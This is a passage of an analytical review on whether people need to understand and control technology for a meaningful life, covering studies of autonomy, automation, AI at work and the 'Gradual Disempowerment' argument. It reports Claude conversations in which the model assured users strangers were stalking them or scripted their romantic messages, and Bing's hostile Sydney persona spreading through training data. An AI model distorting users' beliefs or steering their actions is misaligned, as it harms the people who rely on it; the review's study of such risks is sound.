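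Costin and Vignoles cite a study by Martela, Ryan and Steger in which people who felt more autonomy, competence and relatedness reported more meaning in life three days later. Costin and Vignoles describe this kind of autonomy as closely related to a sense of control, but the examples of the surgeon's patient and the shop manager suggest that a person can have one without the other. If so, the study is better evidence for the importance of acting willingly than for the importance of control.

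On this theory, software that pressures people should do more harm than software they can't understand. A driver feels controlled when he accepts a ride because a misleading message has made him afraid to log off. He may use an equally opaque translation program to chat with a passenger without feeling controlled. But the theory is about feelings, and people in Nozick's experience machine would also feel willing, competent and loved.

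### Order, and the lack of it

In *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (2013), Samantha Heintzelman, Jason Trent and Laura King tested whether seeing something orderly affects how meaningful people find their lives. In two of their four studies, 214 adults rated photographs of trees, shown either in a pattern that followed the seasons or in random order. Those who saw the pattern later reported more meaning in life. In the other two studies, 229 people read sets of three words. Some sets had a hidden connection ("falling", "actor" and "dust" all go with "star"), and others had none. Those who read the connected words reported more meaning in life. Neither the trees nor the words changed participants' mood.

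The order of a few photographs is unlikely to have much effect on how people see their lives. The four studies averaged about 110 participants each, a small number for detecting such a slight effect, and psychologists have often failed to repeat results of this kind. Heintzelman and her colleagues were cautious too, and think that religious faith, social connections and a sense of self also contribute to meaning, according to a university news release, *Encountering connections may make life feel more meaningful says MU psychologist*.

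Even if the result is sound, it gives little support to the idea that people need to understand technology, because the participants didn't have to understand anything. Those who read the connected words encountered regularity, but according to the news release they weren't even aware of the connections. A reliable refrigerator also provides regularity, and explaining how a language model works wouldn't make its answers more regular.

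Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky took the opposite approach and made people feel that they lacked control, in six experiments reported in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008). One method was to give participants random feedback on a task, so that nothing they tried affected how well they seemed to do. Afterwards, they were more likely to see images in grainy pictures that contained none. Participants who lacked control also saw false connections in stock market information, suspected conspiracies and developed superstitions. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that people who can't control events look harder for order in them. The effect was smaller when participants had first been able to affirm themselves, for example by thinking about a value important to them.

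If people react in this way, opaque technology could have serious consequences for a society, because people who felt powerless over these systems would start to see plots behind them. Costin and Vignoles mention a related theory that people may want control mainly because it helps them see the world as orderly. If so, anything else that makes the world seem orderly, such as a trusted government or a belief in God, could take the place of control.

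But the experiments have not replicated well. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder ran seven of their own, reported in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). They found no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, belief in the paranormal or the tendency to detect living agents where there are none, and their statistical analysis gave positive evidence that there was no effect. When they repeated an earlier meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, they found a fairly small effect and strong signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had published successful experiments more often than unsuccessful ones.

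A Norwegian thesis, *Rationality and perception*, also failed to find the effect. Participants who felt a lack of control were, if anything, more reluctant to report a pattern. *Lacking Control*, which reports two experiments, offers a possible reason for the mixed results. People who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory images, but those who lacked it in good circumstances saw fewer than people with full control. This fits the common experience of airline passengers, who hardly think about the pilot until the plane begins to shake. However, these are only two experiments, and many others have failed to find the effect.

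Van Elk and Lodder suspect that the replications failed because of one popular method. Researchers often ask participants to remember a time when they had no control, but ten minutes of remembering may not make anyone feel powerless. So the failed replications don't show that real powerlessness is harmless. Laboratories aren't allowed to subject participants to the lack of control experienced by a man who has spent six years trying to get a welfare office to correct his file.

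### Richer countries and religious people

In a 2014 paper, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used the Gallup World Poll, which had asked people in 132 countries whether they felt that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. If control over nature made life feel meaningful, we would expect people in rich countries to be more likely to say so. The finding perhaps fits Weber's remark about the peasant who dies having had enough of life.

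People in the poorer countries were more religious, which explained some of the difference in meaning even after Oishi and Diener allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. Like the believer who accepts God's answer to Job, they may have found meaning through faith without having control or full understanding.

Costin and Vignoles found that religious participants in their larger study scored higher than the others on meaning and on all three of its parts. Mattering predicted meaning a month later in both groups, but coherence predicted it only for religious participants, and purpose only for the non-religious. Perhaps a believer may find meaning by seeing how events fit God's plan, while an unbeliever has to choose a direction for herself. But this was an exploratory analysis of smaller groups, and the effect of coherence became too weak to distinguish from chance when the researchers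 left purpose out of the calculation.

These findings neither confirm nor refute P2, the premise that a meaningful life requires leading one's own life. P2 is about whether people's lives have meaning, and the Gallup question recorded only whether people felt that they did. A defender of P2 could say that someone who has never chosen her work, her husband or her religion may be wrong to call her life meaningful. It would be presumptuous to tell her so, but a survey can't show that the claim is false.

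National wealth is also a poor measure of how far people lead their own lives. Unlike most warehouse workers, a farmer in a poor country understands her tools and decides what to do each morning. But she may have no control over whether her children survive a fever. Her answer to Gallup could reflect her mastery of her tools, her closeness to her family or her faith, and we can't tell which from the poll. The comparison does count against the belief that people automatically find their lives more meaningful as their society gains power over its surroundings. It also gives little support to the view that machines have made life in rich countries less meaningful, since religion declined in many of them partly for other reasons.

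### Buttons that do nothing

The New York Times reported in 2004 that New York City had disconnected more than 2,500 of its roughly 3,250 pedestrian crossing buttons years earlier, when computers took over the timing of the lights. People kept pressing them, and since the light always changed eventually, they couldn't tell from experience that the buttons didn't work. Some office thermostats don't control the temperature either.

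A pedestrian who presses a crossing button that does nothing may feel in control but isn't. The reverse is also common, as when a tenant doesn't know they have a legal right to challenge a rent increase. Psychologists mostly measure how much control people feel they have, so we can learn little from their findings about whether people need actual control. In the nursing home, the talk about responsibility may have changed residents' sense of control more than their actual control.

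Researchers disagree about how readily people believe they have control when they don't. In a classic 1975 experiment, Langer sold lottery tickets for a dollar and later offered to buy them back. People who had chosen their own ticket asked for more than $8 on average, while those who had been given one asked for about $2, although all the tickets had the same chance of winning. Langer called this an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) gives two other explanations. The tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have liked theirs better. They may also have expected to feel more regret if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. In the paper's own experiments, choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win unless it really improved their chances.

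If people are harder to fool than Langer thought, that is reassuring, because dummy controls are easy to make. A company that owned a video feed could add a slider marked "more surprising" and connect it to nothing. If only the feeling of control mattered, this slider would be as good as a working one until someone found out. A viewer who did find out would probably be angry that she had wasted her time and that the company had let her believe she had a say. The feeling of control would also have made her less likely to try something that worked, such as leaving.

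Researchers in this area have studied understanding much less than control. Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people understood devices such as zips, and Costin and Vignoles asked people about meaning in life, but neither study tested whether the two are linked. Researchers could test this directly by teaching a randomly chosen half of a device's daily users how it works, then asking all of them a few months later about coherence, purpose and mattering. The other half would need equally interesting lessons about something else, since people may feel better simply for having learned something. If the device were a language model, the lessons would be incomplete, because nobody yet fully understands how one works.

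## What studies of automation and AI use have found

When a hospital pharmacy installed a robot to fetch drugs from its shelves, the effect on staff depended on their jobs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. The assistants, who used to know where every drug belonged, now loaded packets where the robot directed them, and they felt less competent and less free. The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but they gained status because the robot often broke down and only they were allowed to repair it. An assistant who knew how to fix the fault still had to wait for a technician.

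*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) takes this case from a 2012 study by Barrett and colleagues. The case shows why it is hard to test P3, the premise that technology shapes lives while becoming harder to understand and influence. People who feel worse after a machine arrives may have lost understanding or control, but they may also have lost variety or status. The assistants lost control, variety and status together. An assistant who could have repaired the robot still understood it, but that understanding helped her little without permission to use it.

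### Robots in European industry

Nikolova and colleagues combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on the number of industrial robots per 10,000 workers in each of 14 industries. The surveys asked workers whether they felt their work was useful and fulfilling, and how much they could decide the order, speed and methods of their tasks. Nikolova and colleagues call the second measure autonomy, but it is closer to control, because a worker can decide how to do a job she would never have chosen.

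A simple comparison of industries could mislead, because a struggling firm might both buy robots and treat its staff worse. To reduce this problem, Nikolova and colleagues used instrumental variables. This technique uses only the growth in robots predicted by some outside factor, which should affect how workers feel only through the robots. They estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker lowers the meaningfulness of work by 0.9 per cent and autonomy by 1 per cent.

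These effects are small, but robot numbers have grown fast. Nikolova and colleagues calculate that if the food industry raised its use of robots 7.5-fold, to the level of the car industry, meaningfulness would fall by 6.8 per cent and autonomy by 7.5 per cent. They get these figures by multiplying the effect of one doubling by 7.5, but a 7.5-fold rise is just under three doublings. If each doubling had the same effect, meaningfulness would fall by less than 3 per cent.

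The loss of autonomy came entirely from workers with repetitive tasks, and there was no loss among people who worked with computers. Nikolova and colleagues interpret working with a computer as being in control of the machine. If they are right, this is good evidence that control matters, but the measure is rough, because a bookkeeper at a car factory also works with a computer and may never go near a robot. The loss of meaning was much the same whatever tasks people did, so control of the machine didn't protect meaning, even if it protected autonomy.

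Lost understanding is an unlikely explanation for either result. Engineers know how a welding robot works, and the surveys didn't ask whether workers did. Monotony is a more likely explanation. Nikolova and colleagues cite a study by Gorny and Woodard of American and European workers in jobs that computer-controlled equipment could do. These workers were less satisfied than others, mainly because their jobs were monotonous and seemed to have little meaning, not because they feared losing them. In Norway, however, Schwabe and Castellacci found that fear of replacement did make workers less satisfied, and 40 per cent of their sample had that fear.

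The European study also can't show what happened to any particular worker. It measures exposure to robots by industry, so a canteen cook at a car factory counts as highly exposed. The survey covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out those who lost theirs to robots, and they may have lost more meaning than anyone who stayed.

### AI at work

By contrast, a German study of AI found no significant harm to workers' job satisfaction, mental health or satisfaction with life, according to The Debrief's *The Worst-Case Scenarios Are Not Inevitable*. Osea Giuntella and colleagues (2025) used two decades of data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people every year, to compare workers in occupations exposed to AI with workers in other occupations. Exposed workers' health even improved somewhat, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. When Giuntella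 and colleagues used workers' own reports of their exposure instead, they did find small falls in satisfaction with life and work.

The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so the study doesn't cover how people feel about working with language models. Occupation is also an imprecise guide to what someone does at work. A translator who uses AI for every page counts as no more exposed than one who refuses to use it. Still, the study has the advantage of following the same people over time, and its result makes it hard to argue that working near opaque systems is enough to make people miserable.

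An earlier Chinese study was more favourable still. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* used a 2018 survey and found better mental health where factories used AI, especially among low-skilled workers and those born before 1980. This was partly because the working environment was better. The survey covered only one point in time, so healthier workers may simply have been employed at more modern factories. But the explanation is plausible, since workers who no longer breathe paint fumes may not mind being unable to explain how the spraying machine works.

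Algorithmic management, in which software assigns people's work and monitors how they do it, is a harder test because the system directs the worker. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026) examined data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. Those more exposed to AI systems, algorithmic allocation of work and automated tracking reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The hypothesis was that such systems harm people by making them feel threatened, but the data didn't support this. Reduced autonomy and less use of skills are possible causes, but the study didn't demonstrate either. It also combined technologies that should be considered separately, since an employee may welcome a program that drafts her letters but hate one that times her breaks.

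### Approving what a machine has written

An experiment can vary how much control people have while they use the same machine, so it can separate control from everything that comes with it more easily than a survey can. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, they randomly assigned the students to three ways of working. Some let the AI produce the idea, outline, draft and edits, and could only accept or reject them. Others came up with the idea and outline themselves and left the writing to the AI. The rest worked with the AI from start to finish.

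All three groups took about the same time. Students who could only approve were less satisfied with the process and with the AI's help than the other students. When Hosanagar and Ahn asked students whether the process had been flexible enough to achieve what they wanted, the approvers' average rating fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second. The other groups' ratings had no comparable fall, but the difference between the groups' changes could have been due to chance. Readers' ratings of the quality of the approvers' stories also fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to those of students who collaborated throughout.

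In their essays about the experience, students who could only approve expressed less pride and less sense of partnership with the AI. One wrote of feeling "super removed from the content of the story". After a correction for testing ten themes, the difference in partnership was still statistically significant, but the difference in pride narrowly missed significance. A language model coded the essays, and a person checked a fifth of them.

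No group learned how ChatGPT works, so differences in that knowledge can't explain the results. The students who set the direction and then left the writing to the AI were about as content as those who stayed involved throughout. Controlling every sentence may therefore matter less than choosing the story's direction. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research with a similar result, in which employees found work with AI more meaningful if they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome.

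The students who could only approve also had a duller task, so the experiment doesn't fully separate control from variety. They weren't allowed to contribute their own ideas, a restriction few employers would impose. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because people want to use their own judgement. That is plausible, but they tested only one model, and an old one. Some students might not mind only approving stories if the model wrote far better than they could, while others might mind more.

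Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people work after they stop using AI. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a summary by the team, describes four studies in which more than 3,500 participants did ordinary office tasks such as brainstorming and drafting emails. According to Fortune (2025), some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. ChatGPT improved the work on the first task. On the second, those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't, and sometimes slightly worse. They also enjoyed the work less. The team reported an average fall in motivation of 11 per cent and a rise in boredom of 20 per cent.

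Wu and her colleagues think people lose motivation because AI makes them feel that they aren't fully in charge of the result. But Dataconomy (2025) reports that when people went back to working alone, their sense of control rose and their motivation fell. If lack of control were the cause, regaining it should have helped, unless the feeling of detachment lingers. A simpler explanation is that working alone seems tedious by contrast, as walking home might after a taxi ride, even though the walker has more control. This contrast might wear off by the next morning, or it might recur all day in a job that keeps switching between the two ways of working. We can't tell which from experiments in which people do one task right after another.

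Students often respond differently from the office workers in Wu's study. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation. This doesn't contradict Wu's result, because ChatGPT wrote much of the workers' emails for them, while an AI tutor helps students with essays they still have to write.

### Skills that fade or never form

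Someone who relies on AI may also become worse at the work itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

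The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. Perhaps the doctors could still recognize an adenoma but had got used to a machine that drew boxes around anything suspicious, and looked less hard without it. The reason hardly matters to the patient, who relies on the doctor to notice what the machine misses. Buijsman and colleagues feared that loan officers would lose this same safeguard.

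Shen and Tamkin (2026) come closer to measuring lost understanding in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic. They had 52 programmers complete a task using an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on the library afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users didn't finish the task significantly faster. But those who asked the assistant to explain things, rather than only having it write code, did much better in the quiz than those who delegated everything.

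The study was small, and the programmers took the quiz straight after the task, so some might have learned the library later. The AI users lacked understanding of the library, not of the AI. Clara lacked the same sort of understanding when a machine gave her a proof she couldn't follow, and people can lose it even if researchers learn everything about how the machine works. This understanding matters little for a program that someone will run once, but a great deal for one they will have to repair.

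### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of people handing over their judgement to AI, and it covers private life as well as work. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

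A woman might ask Claude whether to leave her job. Claude would disempower her in the first way if it wrongly convinced her that she was unfit for any other work. It would do so in the second way if it led her to put salary first when she cares more about creative work, and in the third if she knew what she wanted but sent a cover letter Claude had written that left out her real reasons for applying.

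This definition is closer to autonomy than to agency, and it doesn't mention how the system works. Under it, a woman who knows nothing about language models can be fully empowered, while a specialist who lets one write all her messages to her husband may not be. Losing a skill doesn't automatically count as disempowerment either, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver. But the first part of the definition is so broad that it also counts anyone who believes a mistake in a newspaper as slightly disempowered.

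A researcher who sees only one conversation can rarely know what the user really values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Asking "should I send this now?" would be a mild case of handing over action, and letting Claude make decisions in many parts of one's life would be a severe one. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives roughly these rates per conversation:

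| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent about software. In the worst cases, Claude assured people that strangers were stalking them, or wrote their romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

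Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found evidence that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. They think the true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. But regret is an unreliable sign that Claude led someone to act against their values, since people also regret messages they wrote without help. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody has counted how often friends and relatives have the same effect. A sister who always takes her brother's side may confirm just as many of his suspicions about his wife.

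Perhaps the most disturbing result is that users gave a larger share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often because they had come to regret it. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. Training an AI only to please people in the moment could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer and tested it on 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. The model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

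According to Anthropic, Claude wasn't pushing people towards anything, and they were giving up their judgement voluntarily. If so, they differ from the kind master's slave because they can end the conversation whenever they like. Deference isn't always a mistake, as Hardwig argued about doctors, but it is one when the adviser knows no more than the person asking, and Claude hears only one side when someone asks about their marriage. Following its advice may not do much good even when it does no harm. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to wellbeing. The title of one summarises its result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

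*Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom worked for Anthropic at the time of the study. Anthropic supplied the conversations, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 rated them. The company had an interest in finding few problems, though it published results that were unflattering to its product. The other two authors had already co-written a well-known argument that AI will gradually erode human influence, so they may have been inclined to find more. Outsiders can't read the private conversations, but the team published its instructions to the rating model so that other companies could repeat the study.

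The check on those ratings was lenient. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would have met that standard on every conversation except those the human rated severe.

The study also has some evidence on P3, which is about change over time. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. But the users who left ratings may have changed, or people may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. The increase is consistent with people handing over more of their judgement, but doesn't establish that they are.

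### Go since AlphaGo

Professional Go players have faced AI that can beat them for longer than most people have used chatbots. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game, but the professionals who kept playing got better at it.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the gap, the better they rated the decision. Players' decisions became significantly better after AI surpassed them. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and such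 moves became more closely linked to good decisions.

This suggests that people can grow by working with something they don't understand. No Go player can explain how billions of small calculations inside a program produce a move in one corner of the board rather than another. But players can try a different move, see how the program replies, and repeat this a hundred times in a morning. They come to understand Go better. They also keep control, because they decide what to study and have to play their tournament games without help.

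Part of the improvement may be imitation. A program judged the play, so a player who memorised an AI's openings would score better whether or not he knew why they worked. A move can also be new to the record of human games because the player learned it from a program. Other things changed over those 71 years too, but the rise began when strong programs appeared, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

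Playing better doesn't necessarily make a player's life more meaningful. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo some months before Lee Sedol lost to it. Fan then helped its makers test it, and said that playing against it had improved his game and changed how he saw Go. Lee had much more to lose. He understood the game as well as anyone alive, and he never had to follow AlphaGo's choice of moves. But he lost his place at the top and his belief that the best human play was the best Go there was. Two players are too few to generalize from, but Lee's case looks like one of lost status, which an explanation of how AlphaGo worked wouldn't have restored.

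### The control people say they want

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Of these, 59 per cent thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 55 per cent wanted more control. In June 2025, Pew surveyed about 5,000 adults, and roughly six in ten wanted more control.

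A survey can't show whether people have lost control they once had, because few ever had a say in how a bank or an employer used software. Respondents may also have meant different things by "control", such as turning off the AI summary above their search results or stopping an algorithm from reading their job application. People also tend to say yes when a pollster offers them more of something good with no trade-off.

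The experts presumably understood AI much better than the public did. Fewer of them said they had little or no control over its use in their own lives, but 46 per cent still did. They were also just as likely as the public to want more control, at 57 per cent. Knowing how a hiring program ranks applicants doesn't let an engineer stop an employer from using it.

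## Whether a society can still steer itself

A country can steer its power grid, even though the grid depends on thousands of people and machines responding to one another and no single engineer steers it. Suppose there is a blackout during a cold week in January, and the operators publish records showing that two power stations froze. After a debate, parliament votes to pay for spare capacity, and engineers build it. If the new stations turn out to be a waste of money, a later parliament can close them.

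Collective agency is a group's ability to form aims and achieve them by acting together. The group needs shared information, a way to make decisions, and the power to carry them out and reverse them. A society can lose one of these and keep the others. Its citizens may vote freely but rely on false records, or they may know what is wrong but have nobody who can fix it.

Technology might therefore be getting harder for individuals to influence even while their society as a whole can still influence it, so P3 could be true of each person but not of their society. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that societies create structures, mostly unintentionally, that shape what their members can do and even what they want. He calls it collective self-determination when people jointly bring those structures closer to their values. A town does this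 on a small scale when it votes to close some of the streets that rerouted cars have filled.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose the ability to steer itself without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in AI capabilities. The argument has six steps.

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
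2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI that replaces this work and thought weakens both influences.
4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI can help them do it more effectively.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
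6. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to influence outcomes, and perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

The most distinctive part of the argument is that institutions serve people because they need people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of money.

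This outcome could arise without any company wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Students who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which leaves firms with fewer skilled people to hire. In the milder version, people live comfortably on shares or government payments but have little effect on what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

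States have also needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Police recruited from the population may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would find it even easier to ignore its people.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now also write, select and pass on ideas. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and some of this text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in another company's model. The harm was small,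 and people did much of the spreading, but Sydney also spread because machines could easily reproduce it.

Using a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one can create new risks. If AI takes people's wages, for example, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer needed their taxes. The payments might still be worthwhile, but they would make a failure of democracy much more dangerous.

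### Whether people would let it happen

Democracies already spend a great deal on people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Norway receives large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and have working children, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. This reply is fair, but it suggests that a state may need its people's labour to become democratic and can then stay democratic for decades while needing it less. Nobody knows whether a state could stay democratic without needing their labour at all.

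Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as driving change and people as passive. Critics often make the same charge against Ellul. According to Jedlička, such gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it, and they leave out conflict. Expectations can change what happens, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may form movements, strike or elect governments that restrict it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people expecting very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

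This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but not to expect a good outcome, since Jedlička thinks such conflicts could themselves be the most serious disruption. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and that a country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind its rivals. But many governments eventually restricted smoking. Timing is the harder problem, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. People can therefore resist most effectively early on, when they have the least evidence that anything is wrong.

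The claim that the loss would be permanent needs separate support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Evidence that companies delegate more decisions to AI every year would support only the first condition. Kulveit and colleagues explain how strikes, elections and protests could each become weaker, but not why people in every country would lose every way to regain influence. To track the loss of influence, they suggest measures including AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Until researchers have such measurements over time, the claim that societies are losing influence rests on a plausible mechanism, with little direct evidence of a decline.

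### Whether aligned AI could speak for people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its user would not be enough to protect people, because institutions can drift even when every system does what its user asks. They still include AI delegates among their remedies. Each citizen could have one to read new bills, bargain with companies and lobby on her behalf.

Suppose the owners of two haulage firms would both rather keep their drivers. Each expects the other to switch to driverless trucks and undercut him, so each tells his AI to arrange the switch. The AIs do as they are told, and both owners get a result they didn't want. AI delegates might help by negotiating an agreement that the owners would never have found time to work out. They could do less for the drivers, because even a delegate that argues a driver's case better than he could has little to bargain with if nobody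 needs his labour and his vote no longer matters.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose their autonomy even if AI acted in humanity's best interests. He compares their position to conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of an adult who can't manage his own affairs. Once AI reliably made better choices than people, they could either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to its decisions. Krook thinks nothing could compensate for the loss of autonomy, and notes that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy.

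Slavery is too strong a comparison for someone who lets an AI choose her dinner and can ignore it tomorrow. Krook also assumes that people want only the best result, but parents often let a child choose badly so that he learns. Conservatorship is still a useful comparison, because a person can't simply dismiss a guardian as she could a delegate. People have real power to dismiss aligned AI only if they could manage without it, as with the off switch for a superintelligence.

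### Good decisions that citizens can't follow

A society could keep the power to stop using its AI and still not know whether it should. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so it threatens legitimacy, which public procedures need in order to have rightful authority over people.

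Some philosophers judge legitimacy by results and others by how a procedure treats people. Danaher thinks both matter. A court that tortured witnesses to reach accurate verdicts would still be illegitimate, and a respectful procedure wouldn't justify plainly terrible decisions. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that citizens are entitled to reasons they can understand, even if such rulers decide well.

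A tax office might use a program to choose whom to audit. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program relies on, not just know that it looks for likely tax evaders, though they needn't follow every calculation. The program may raise money for public services and may be less biased than human inspectors. Danaher looks for ways to keep these benefits and citizens' participation, rather than concluding that the office should scrap the program.

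Human review is one such way, but reviewers can't do much with a program nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, they become the new elite. Citizens could each have an AI to explain the government's AI, but they would then depend on whoever built their own. Danaher adds that in teams of people and chess computers, top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. He doubts that any single remedy would be enough but allows that a combination might be.

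One objection is that citizens never understood central banking either. Few voters can explain how a rise in interest rates affects the price of bread, and Weber expected even economists to disagree about how money works. Danaher discusses deference to experts in general. He calls it a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and warns that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He must still accept either that central banks already lack some legitimacy or that citizens need to understand less than he says.

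Central banking looks less troubling when one considers what people can do about it. In many countries the bank has a public inflation target, publishes its reasons and answers questions from legislators. Outside economists can argue that it is wrong, and the legislature can change its mandate. Now suppose the bank hands its decisions to an AI that keeps inflation closer to the target but gives no reasons that anyone can check. Most citizens would understand about as much as before, but outside economists could no longer find a flaw in the reasoning before it affected prices. The example therefore supports the view that most citizens can do without understanding, but not that everyone can do without it.

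### To whom the powerful owe an explanation

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of other people who cannot do the same in return. Governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Governments do this, and so do companies that decide what people may post online. Lazar holds that when the stakes are high, those who govern need justified aims, proper procedures and a right to their position, which comes from democratic authorisation. They must also meet a "publicity requirement", under which the people they govern must be able to determine whether the procedures are proper and whether those who govern have a right to their position.

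To show why, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a man to pick up litter that he didn't drop. She can't prove that she is a constable, so he has no more reason to obey her than to obey anyone else. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

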